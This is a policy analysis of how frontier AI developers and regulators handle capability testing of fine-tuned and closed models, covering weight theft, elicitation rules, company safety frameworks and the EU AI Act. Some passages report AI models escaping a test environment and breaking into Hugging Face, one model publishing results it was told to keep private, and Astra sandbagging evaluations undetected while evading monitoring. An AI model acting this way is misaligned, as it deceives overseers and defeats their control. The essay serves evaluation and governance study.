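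Outsiders are less confident. Transformer calls the cybersecurity of AI companies "lacking, to put it mildly". *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out 262 security controls for protecting weights against organised criminals and insiders. They cover 31 lines of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed to be introduced over six to 12 months. The report sets a standard to work towards and does not rate any company. Still, RAND was proposing it in August 2026, more than a year after OpenAI adopted a testing rule that normally relies on the weights staying private. The standard is also designed to stop criminals and insiders, while the most capable thieves are probably governments.

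The incidents of July 2026 also count against the premise, although nobody stole any weights. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped an isolated test environment. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed the same week, an unreleased model was told to keep its benchmark results private but posted them on a public website. Weights are much larger than a set of results, so their transfer is easier to detect. But companies rely partly on the same barriers to contain models and to stop stolen data from leaving, and those barriers failed.

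OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August the company introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. On 18 November it described further measures, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

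Theft of any particular model may well be unlikely, but the more models a company has to guard, the harder it is to believe that none will be stolen. If each of ten models had an independent 2% chance of theft, the chance of losing at least one would be about 18%. The true figure could be higher or lower, partly because one break-in might expose several models at once.

Premise 5 also involves circular reasoning, because OpenAI decides how well to protect a model partly from a test it normally runs on the assumption that nobody will steal the model. In the earlier hypothetical, the developer would record 55% and give the model the protection meant for models below High, even though a thief could raise the result to 64%, above the 60% threshold, by training the model in biology.

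A defender of the rule can reasonably reply that a government able to steal a frontier model probably doesn't need the model's help to make a known pathogen. The High threshold in biology is about help for novices, so theft matters for that threshold mainly if the thief sells or publishes the weights. The defender can also point out that OpenAI no longer waits for a test to prove that its leading models are High before it applies the safeguards for that level, so those safeguards don't depend on the test result. Such dependence could still cause trouble at the Critical level.

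### What a refusal-free variant can hide

The evidence on premise 4 is mixed. Training gpt-oss on hacking challenges barely improved it, but ordinary training on life-science data raised GPT-Rosalind-5.5's score on an important laboratory test by nine points.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. A refusal-free variant of such a model might answer every question and still score below its real ability, and testers who read its reasoning might find nothing wrong. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, training on correct answers to the same task was what restored hidden performance.

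OpenAI replies that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra's hacking scores also don't suggest that it was holding back on those skills, since it scored 100% on ExploitBench and fine-tuning couldn't raise that score. This reasoning is much less help when a model scores 40% on a test, because fine-tuning might raise it.

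OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists two possible responses to a model that may be sandbagging. OpenAI can use elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging, or it can make a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. Neither response depends on whether the company will release the weights. So if OpenAI cannot rule out that a closed model is sandbagging, its own framework gives it a reason to fine-tune the model or add a margin to the score.

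### Cost, speed and the danger of the test

A practical argument, separate from the five premises, is that developers release models often and worst-case fine-tuning needs specialists, data and time. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra. Training a biology version and a hacking version of each would have meant six projects like the one for gpt-oss. The effort would be hard to justify for smaller updates.

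For flagship models, the argument is weaker than it was in 2025 because OpenAI has since accepted much larger overheads and delays for safety. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training. The scarce resource is probably expert time, and a few weeks of it per flagship would be a modest addition to what OpenAI already does.

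A better practical objection is that the test creates the dangerous capabilities it is meant to detect. A copy of Astra trained for cyberattacks would be more dangerous than Astra and an obvious target for theft. The developer can isolate the copy and delete it afterwards, but isolation can fail, as it did in July.

This objection applies much more to hacking than to biology. A biology version that only answers questions can't make anything by itself, and testers can run many of the tests without internet access. The limited evidence so far also suggests fine-tuning is more informative in biology. So if a developer can make only one worst-case version of a closed model, biology looks like the better choice. That conclusion rests on very few models, and a single large gain from hacking training would overturn it.

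### Models already treated as above a threshold

A developer that already treats a model as High and applies the safeguards might also argue that it can skip the test, because a higher score could not change its decision.

This is correct for the High threshold. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 without having proved that it was. In December, it was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fine-tuning these models for biology or hacking could not have moved them into High in a field where OpenAI already treated them as High.

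But there is another threshold above it. With S₀ again as the score from the ordinary test and S₁ as the score after worst-case fine-tuning, the extra test changes the rating only when a threshold lies between them:

S₀ < threshold ≤ S₁

Once a model has a precautionary High rating, only the Critical threshold remains in this comparison. The gap between S₀ and S₁ can be the same size as before, but it now matters only if the model is close to Critical. To reach Critical in biology, a model would have to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or be able to make a pathogen without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

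OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on automated benchmarks and assessments by experts, who found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a hardened browser and an operating system and combine them into working attacks. In its account, OpenAI does not mention fine-tuning a version for hacking. This was unnecessary because Astra crossed the Critical threshold without it, and the framework has no higher level for a fine-tuned version to reach.

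OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, High rather than Critical. If training in hacking would have raised Sol to Critical, then OpenAI developed and released a Critical model without the safeguards it requires at that level. There is no particular sign that this happened. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical, although that model's published scores reflect its willingness more than how far someone could raise its skill.

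Fine-tuning Sol might also have given OpenAI an earlier warning about Astra. On 7 August the company said it had concluded the night before, based on evaluations from the past few days, that it could not rule out Critical capability. It then had to pause internal work on a model that people there were already using. The framework calls for extra safeguards when a model is *forecast* to reach Critical, and testing a fine-tuned version of the current flagship is one way to guess what the next one will do without fine-tuning. Judging by gpt-oss, fine-tuning Sol might have revealed little, but a few weeks' notice would have been valuable.

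A higher score can matter even when the rating stays the same. The Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI lists the model's level of capability as one factor in that judgment. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. Filters and monitoring are supposed to handle the remaining 8.5%. How reliable they need to be depends on how much damage one successful request could do.

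More elicitation can also lower a rating. A developer makes a precautionary designation because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and the most demanding test has the best chance of ruling it out. If specialists trained a model hard on biology and it still fell well short of the threshold, the developer would have a reason to relax safeguards that inconvenience honest users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including interruptions to legitimate security work. The evidence of Astra's hacking ability is too strong to support a lower rating, but the test could be worth running for a model rated High only as a precaution.

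### Four alternative rules

A developer that wanted more protection than the current rule gives could run fine-tuning tests on every flagship, or only on those that score near a threshold. It could instead add a safety margin to the ordinary test score, or run fine-tuning tests on a model only when customers are given access to hosted fine-tuning. Four invented models show how these rules differ. The threshold is 60%, and one of the models, Elm, deliberately underperforms on the ordinary test.

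| Model | Ordinary test | After worst-case fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40% | 45% |
| Birch | 52% | 61% |
| Cedar | 58% | 59% |
| Elm | 45% | 65% |

If the developer neither fine-tunes the four models nor adds a margin, it rates them all below the threshold. Those ratings are wrong for Birch and Elm when the user can fine-tune them. In the table below, "near" means within 10 points of the threshold, the margin is also 10 points, and Birch is the only model that customers can fine-tune.

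| Rule | Models to fine-tune | Catches | Gets wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune every flagship | All four | Birch and Elm | None of these | Expert time, and a dangerous version of every model to guard |
| Fine-tune near a threshold | Birch and Cedar | Birch | Misses Elm | The same for fewer models, often just before release |
| Add a safety margin | None | Birch | Misses Elm; overrates Cedar | Unneeded restrictions on Cedar's users |
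| Fine-tune when hosted fine-tuning opens | Birch | Birch | Misses Elm | Small, and only for models on the service |

Requiring tests when hosted fine-tuning opens is the option closest to OpenAI's existing framework, which counts "enabling finetuning" as a change that may require a new assessment. OpenAI would only need to add that the assessment must include fine-tuning through the service customers will use, with the same limits. This would be inexpensive and would measure a real danger. But it would not cover fine-tuning by thieves or insiders, and it would rarely apply at OpenAI once the company has closed its service.

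The safety margin also takes few resources and avoids creating a dangerous model. But it is hard to set, and OpenAI has not published the size of its own margins. Rosalind's scores rose on one biology test and fell on another, so a margin taken from one model and one test could be badly wrong for the next. A developer can find a sensible figure only by fine-tuning some models and measuring the gains. Catching Elm would require a margin of 15 points, which would restrict many harmless models.

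Fine-tuning near a threshold puts the effort where it is most likely to change a decision, and it would have spared Cedar's users. But it relies on the ordinary score to select which models get the better test, so it misses Elm. It can also start too late. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. At that pace, one model can be well below a threshold and its successor above it, with none in between to trigger the test. The developer would still notice that the successor had crossed the threshold, but it would have lost the time it needed to prepare safeguards.

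A developer could combine these rules by applying a margin to every release and fine-tuning any model that crosses a threshold only because of the margin. Cedar's users would then not face restrictions based on a guess. About once a year, the developer could also fine-tune a flagship that looks safely below the next threshold. This would test whether the margin was still wide enough, and it is the only part of the plan that might find a model like Elm.

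## What other developers promise about fine-tuned models

OpenAI's competitors have their own frameworks, which differ on whether testers must fine-tune a model to find out what it can do and whether the rules cover versions that the developer or its customers fine-tune later. They also differ on whether either of these depends on the developer releasing the weights. A company whose framework leaves one of these questions open may still run the test, but it has made no commitment that others can hold it to.

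METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares many of these policies. One element METR looks for is "full capability elicitation", an intention to test a model in a way that doesn't underestimate what it can do. A company could try to meet this with good prompts and tools alone, so two companies' policies can share the element while making quite different promises about fine-tuning.

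### Anthropic's 1% rule

In September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which made fine-tuning part of the definition of a dangerous model (Anthropic, 2023). The policy's next safety level, ASL-3, was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. A model qualified if it met either condition already, or could do so after further work costing "less than 1% of the total training cost". That work included fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and prompts, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of.

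Anthropic's limit would be $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The limit rises with the cost of the model, so a $500 million model would call for up to $5 million of elicitation, even though attackers don't have more money when a developer spends more. OpenAI's promise of December 2023 had no such figure.

The rule applied whether or not Anthropic meant to release the weights, because Anthropic was concerned that someone might steal a model and fine-tune it. Anthropic therefore wanted the rating to reflect the model's underlying knowledge and abilities. Trained refusals could not lower the rating, since a thief could "almost certainly" remove them within the 1% limit. OpenAI's April 2025 rule leaves out this reasoning.

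Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It committed to fine-tuning partly trained models for some of these tests. It also designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. If Anthropic later found it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

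A high score could also have severe consequences. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A few points gained through fine-tuning could therefore, in principle, have required Anthropic to halt a training run.

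Separate rules covered models fine-tuned for customers. If Anthropic offered automated fine-tuning, it had to filter the training data for harmful material and run an automated check that the finished models had kept their "harmlessness features". That check could have detected the weakened refusals in the hospital-letter company's model, but it would not have detected the increased biology capability of a biotechnology firm's model.

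For ASL-3 models, Anthropic added a tougher test of safeguards. Experts would attack the model through every form of access Anthropic offered, including a fine-tuning service or released weights, and the model would pass only if they found no practically important route to catastrophic misuse. Anthropic warned that a model might be unable to pass if the company released the weights or let customers fine-tune without moderation. Releasing the weights therefore made the safeguards harder to defend, but it did not change how hard Anthropic had to look for dangerous abilities.

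The first policy also covered companies that distribute Claude, which matters because customers can fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic promised that its distribution contracts would include a way to hold partners to the same or similar safety measures. It did not say whether the partner or Anthropic would check a customer's fine-tuned version.

### The "realistic attacker" of 2024

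In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic dropped the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer. Testers instead had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before a complete rewrite, kept that clause.

Some promises in the clause are stronger than others. Anthropic told its testers to assume that someone might steal the weights, and so to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. The testers would at least do "basic finetuning" to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Anthropic would only "consider" how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

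In the invented example used earlier, a tester who did only the minimum in Anthropic's clause would measure a score of roughly 55%, that of the refusal-free variant with tools. The clause required Anthropic only to "consider" the biology training that added nine points and took the model over the threshold, so Anthropic could have kept its promise by estimating the effect without doing the training. The clause still required more than OpenAI's later rule does for a closed model, because Anthropic had to think about fine-tuning by an attacker even if it planned to keep the weights private.

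In a footnote, Anthropic said it left headroom in case someone later pushed a model over a threshold, either by modifying it through one of Anthropic's fine-tuning products or by stealing it within months of the test and then modifying it. The headroom covered techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", meaning one that did not build large amounts of special infrastructure or use confidential information. Anthropic admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate and did not say how much headroom it left.

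This footnote comes closer than anything in OpenAI's two versions to making the test of a parent model cover customers' fine-tuned models. Anthropic promised to allow a margin for what customers might do, rather than to test each customer's version for dangerous abilities. A margin is more practical for a service with thousands of versions, but without a figure for its size, an outsider could not tell whether it was large enough to cover a gain like the nine points that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 made on one laboratory test.

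Anthropic disclosed in its changelog for version 2.0 that it had removed the 1% figure and the sixfold buffer, and explained that general requirements would replace them because specific methods can go out of date. OpenAI's April 2025 change log has no comparable entry for its own promise on fine-tuning. Anthropic's reason is fair, since 1% was always an arbitrary figure. But the new wording let Anthropic decide how much money and skill a realistic attacker would have.

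In version 2.2, Anthropic removed "sophisticated" insiders, those with access to the systems that handle the weights, from the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the biological danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be right, but the change makes the assumption of theft more important, because a company that accepts some risk of theft has more reason to find out what a thief could do with the model.

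### What version 3 kept

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The contents page of version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer lists a chapter on capability assessment, which is where the elicitation clause used to be. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, does not require fine-tuning a model to test it. It no longer includes the minimum of basic fine-tuning or the promise to consider what fine-tuning would add for an attacker.

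Anthropic replaced them with recommendations for the whole industry and a new kind of document, the Risk Report. It recommends, for example, that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this one but says it cannot commit unilaterally to all the recommendations. It also says it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

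A strong argument about theft would be hard to make without considering fine-tuning, because a thief can retrain the model. For the most dangerous biological and chemical work, Anthropic refers explicitly to "stolen or modified model weights". In 2026 it also describes the attacker in this case more precisely than it did in 2024, as a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could certainly afford to fine-tune a model, but Anthropic no longer commits to giving its testers the tools the attacker would have.

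Anthropic's Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each model, Anthropic must present evaluations of capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It can treat similar models as a group, but it must explain why they belong together. This makes reusing a parent model's results more demanding than under OpenAI's footnote on its own versions.

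Between reports, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment and automated research. A version Anthropic had trained for biology could come under this rule. The rule probably would not cover a customer's private version, because Anthropic would not have deployed it publicly. It would also be a poor fit for a version specialised in hacking, because none of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

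In the policy's changelog, Anthropic describes version 3.0 only as a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to an announcement for details. Its web page about the policy links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, which contains most of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). The page includes all the earlier versions, so anyone can make the comparison. But someone who read only the changelog would learn that Anthropic removed the 1% figure in 2024, and not that it removed the minimum of basic fine-tuning in 2026. Adler's complaint about OpenAI would apply here to some extent, although Anthropic did make clear that version 3.0 was a major change.

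| Question | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must testers fine-tune the model? | Yes in some tests; the rating allows for fine-tuning and other work costing up to 1% of training | Yes, at a basic level; Anthropic will "consider" what an attacker's fine-tuning would add | No requirement |
| Do the rules cover fine-tuned versions? | Filter customers' data and check that refusals survive | Leave headroom for changes made through Anthropic's fine-tuning products | No rule for customers' versions; Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models |
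| Does it matter whether Anthropic releases the weights? | Not for the capability rating; safeguards become much harder to defend | The same | No separate rule; arguments for safety should cover theft |

"No requirement" in the last column means that Anthropic has not committed either way. It can still fine-tune any model, and its recommendations give it a reason to do so.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The framework's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises that version as requiring evaluations of how close a model is to these levels.

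In the first version, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, a schedule much like Anthropic's. The three-month interval allowed for the possibility that a model could become more dangerous without new pretraining. But it covered only when to test, so a tester could have followed it by running the same prompts every three months.

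In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind came closer to a rule about how to test models. It said it would try to equip a model with suitable scaffolding and other augmentations, so that the tests would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with it. Google DeepMind did not name fine-tuning there, but fine-tuning is an augmentation in the ordinary sense of the word. Business customers can also fine-tune Gemini on Google's cloud platform, so their versions are among the systems people are likely to build. There is therefore a good argument that Google DeepMind should include fine-tuning in its tests of those models. However, the wording would allow the company to answer that it judged scaffolding to be the suitable augmentation.

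This standard covers what people will probably make, while Anthropic's older one covered what a capable attacker could make. The difference matters for closed models because stealing the weights and training them on pathogen data is neither likely nor typical. A tester following this standard may reasonably ignore that scenario, but Anthropic's testers had to assume it could happen.

On its page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". Further training by Google falls naturally within that lifecycle. A customer's fine-tuning is less clearly included, because it creates a new version while the parent model stays unchanged. The most recent edition of the framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), addresses severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models.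 This emphasis on capability makes it unclear whether the framework would cover a version that had lost only its refusals.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA

All five companies had frameworks in 2025, and any of them may have changed its wording since. Meta's is especially relevant because the company has released some models' weights and kept others private. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta said its evaluations would account for how it planned to release a model. It also said it would prepare the test version to reflect the tools and scaffolding a particular attacker might use to make the model more capable.

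Meta's principle resembles OpenAI's rule from two months later, since both companies fit the test to the form of release. OpenAI's example was fine-tuning, while Meta's were tools and scaffolding. Meta's principle still seems to require fine-tuning the model for tests before an open release, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, and an evaluation that ignored this would not reflect the planned release. For a closed model, the same principle would allow Meta to do less.

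Microsoft made the plainest promise of the five. Its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 (unrelated to the OpenAI document of the same name) describes elicitation as including fine-tuning, or prompting and scaffolding, to improve a model's performance on the capability being tested. Microsoft also wanted the effort to reflect the resources of the attackers in its threat models. It did not limit any of this to released weights. But because of the "or", testers who built an excellent scaffold and did no fine-tuning could say they had followed the framework.

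Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, separated tests of a model's maximum capability from tests of its safeguards. Testers would have good reason to fine-tune a model when measuring its maximum capability, but Amazon did not specify a method. It did promise to re-evaluate deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully increase their capabilities. This would cover substantial further training by Amazon itself, but it is less useful for versions fine-tuned by customers, which Amazon would not normally describe as updates to its own model.

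xAI set a numerical limit, but for a different quality. In August 2025, its condition for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. An outsider could check a number like that fairly easily. But it measures a system's willingness with its safeguards on, so a model could meet the limit in March and fail it in April after training on harmless data. The number is also a poor guide to what someone holding the weights could do.

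NVIDIA scored a model's risk by its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Because intended use affects the score, a version fine-tuned for a new purpose could get a different rating from the original model. This method suits customised models better than a rating based on capability alone, but it is less suited to open weights, since people who download a model can use it for purposes NVIDIA never intended.

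| Framework | What the company said about testing | What it left to its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Equip the model with scaffolding and other augmentations | Which augmentations are suitable |
| Meta, February 2025 | Reflect the planned release and an attacker's tools | Whether those tools include fine-tuning |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Fine-tune, or prompt and scaffold, for the capability under test | Which of these to do, and how much |
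| Amazon, February 2025 | Look for the model's greatest capability; test again before major updates | The method, and what counts as major |
| xAI, August 2025 | Keep answers to restricted questions below 1 in 20 | How far a user could retrain the model |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Score capability, intended use and autonomy | How to treat uses it did not intend |

Of these six developers, only Microsoft listed training a model on the capability under test as a way to elicit it, and only Meta tied the elicitation effort closely to the form of release. So OpenAI's approach of April 2025 was not unusual for its time, and an employee of Google DeepMind or Amazon could not have criticised it by pointing to a clear promise from their own company. OpenAI differed from the others because it had made such a promise and then withdrawn it.

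### What the companies have reported

Anthropic apparently does more than its framework requires. Version 3.4 does not require a refusal-free test, but several of the results for Claude Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier snapshot that did not refuse. That would have partly met the old minimum in version 2.2, though it is not the same as training the model in biology. Under its first policy, Anthropic went further and fine-tuned Claude 3 to test its knowledge of weapons and hacking, although Greenblatt and colleagues doubted that the demonstrations it used were strong enough.

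Anthropic has also reported falling short in its first year under the policy. It found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated a model was low. Still, its policy at the time called for close to its best elicitation methods, and testers sometimes left out even step-by-step reasoning, which takes far less work than fine-tuning.

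Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash relies on the test results for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so it shows more about how the company handles coverage than about how it tests. This may be a sound way to save effort on a small update. But if the earlier tests did not include fine-tuning, the later judgement did not account for it either, and the same gap can recur with each new model in the series.

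Meta's statement about planned release would matter most for its open models, where a tampering test would show what people could do with the weights. But of the 2025 open-weight releases that Casper and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with results from a tampering test. So even a developer whose framework fits testing to the form of release may not publish the test that an open release seems to call for.

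### When a broken promise would show

Suppose a developer reports a score of 55% for a closed model, below the threshold of 60%. Someone then obtains the weights, spends $200,000 training the model on biology, and raises the score to 64%. Whether the developer has broken a promise depends almost entirely on a few qualifying words in the promise.

Under Anthropic's 1% rule, the outsider would have a strong case that the rating was wrong. If the model cost $100 million to train, the extra work cost 0.2% of that, well within the limit. To prove it, the outsider would need the model's true training cost, which companies often keep secret. A wrong rating is also not quite a broken promise, because Anthropic might have searched hard and missed what the outsider found. But the policy did specify what Anthropic would then have to do, starting with halting sales to new customers.

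The phrase "realistic attackers" doesn't specify the attacker's budget. A developer could call a test adequate if it had in mind a student with $5,000, but not if it had in mind a criminal group with $1 million. Anthropic's "moderately resourced group" is somewhat narrower, but Anthropic gave no dollar figure, so a group with $200,000 might or might not qualify. OpenAI avoided this problem in the gpt-oss study by describing its assumed attacker at METR's request, which let readers dispute the assumption or check the test against it.

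How much a promise requires depends on its verb as much as on the attacker it describes. Anthropic promised that it "will perform" basic fine-tuning, which could be checked against its records. If the logs showed no such training, or the tested model still refused half the questions, Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that it had kept the promise. Its promise to "consider" the gain from further fine-tuning required only that someone think about it, and a paragraph in an internal report would have been enough. Anthropic could have considered a nine-point gain, judged it unlikely and been wrong without breaking its word.

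OpenAI's example, introduced by "e.g.", names released weights, so it does not directly cover the stolen model. The outsider would have to appeal to the general rule about expected access and argue that OpenAI should have expected a theft. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't, and that its expectation was reasonable at the time. Anthropic's current policy similarly promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, "for example, via capability evaluations", which does not commit Anthropic to any particular evaluation.

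"Where appropriate" gives the developer the most freedom. Google DeepMind says it will involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". A law or contract can determine what is required, but the company decides what is appropriate. To show a breach, an outsider would need evidence that the company thought outside help was appropriate but didn't use it, or that no sensible developer could have thought it inappropriate. The first kind of evidence is usually confidential. Requiring the developer to record and publish its reasons for each such decision would make compliance much easier to check and would reduce its flexibility only a little.

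Precise wording has already led Anthropic to admit that it fell short of its commitments. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported finishing one set of evaluations three days late, which it could notice only because the policy set a three-month interval. It also reported that tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with a general requirement. The longer interval was defensible, since Anthropic had found that the shorter one led to rushed tests. But without a numerical buffer, there is no figure to compare a future test's margin with.

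Outside review can make up for some of this vagueness. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check, roughly once a year, whether the company has followed its main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could show that a Risk Report was late but probably not that the testers should have fine-tuned a model. A separate external review of the Risk Reports could show that fine-tuning was needed. Its reviewers get a version with few or no redactions, judge the strength of Anthropic's reasoning and publish their disagreements. Anthropic wants them to know how evaluations can mislead, and a missing fine-tuning test is an obvious thing to ask about.

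Anthropic must arrange that second review only if a report on a model past the threshold for automated research leaves out so much that the public cannot assess it, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. In every other case, Anthropic says it is working towards arranging such reviews, and its own staff decide whether the argument about stolen weights is strong enough without a fine-tuned model to support it.

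## What the law asks of modified models

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on how developers manage the risks of their most powerful models. These laws place the duty to assess a fine-tuned version mainly on the developer of the parent model. Someone who fine-tunes that model on an ordinary budget has almost no duty to assess the result, whether they use a hosted service or download the weights.

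### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and offers it on the EU market under their own name. The duties are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

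The Act leaves open who the provider is after someone else fine-tunes the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

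For a parent trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is therefore 10²⁵. Fine-tuning it with 10²² operations is a large job, but that is only a thousandth of the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 10²² operations are enough to train a parent with 250 billion weights on nearly 7 billion tokens. With 5,000 letters of 600 tokens each, the hospital-letter company would use about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a two-millionth of the threshold. By the same rule, full supervised fine-tuning crosses the threshold only if it uses about a third as much data as the original training did.

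Developers often keep secret how much computing power they used to train a model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a parent with systemic risk. A company that fine-tuned the parent in the example with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed the limit if it could not find out or estimate the parent's figure, but not if the developer had published it.

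A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier takes on the full duties to assess and reduce risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes only the documentation duties for modifiers, so a company that relied on it could badly underestimate its obligations.

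The Commission first proposed a much lower threshold, which Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts at around 3 × 10²¹ operations. Under that draft, the fine-tune with 10²² operations would have made the company a provider. The final threshold depends on the original model because training on the same data takes more computing power for a larger model, and the Commission wanted to treat models of all sizes equally. It accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold today and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". In the FAQ, it says the high threshold lets most companies build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

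The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones, at least in general terms.

In hosted fine-tuning, the modifier's identity is not obvious, because the customer supplies the data but the developer runs the training. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If that makes the developer the modifier, the customer's version is a further stage of the developer's model, however little computing power the fine-tuning took.

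### What the parent's developer must reassess

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third test does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats any further training by the developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the lifecycle. On this reading, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a later stage of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI must assess it regardless of how much extra training it had.

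*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to align with the code.

The code's safety chapter requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and puts the detailed requirements in an appendix. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must explain how it elicited the model's abilities and compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is "fully elicited". The developer must also add a safety margin that allows for possible under-elicitation and any capability improvements after the tests. AI Lab Watch had wanted OpenAI to adopt such a margin. The code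 requires one for both closed and open models, but its only standard for the margin is that it be "appropriate".

Safeguards must also withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks", given how the developer releases the model. Publishing the weights matters most here, because the developer of an open model can't rely on filters to make up for weakened refusals. The AI Act exempts free, open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they have systemic risk.

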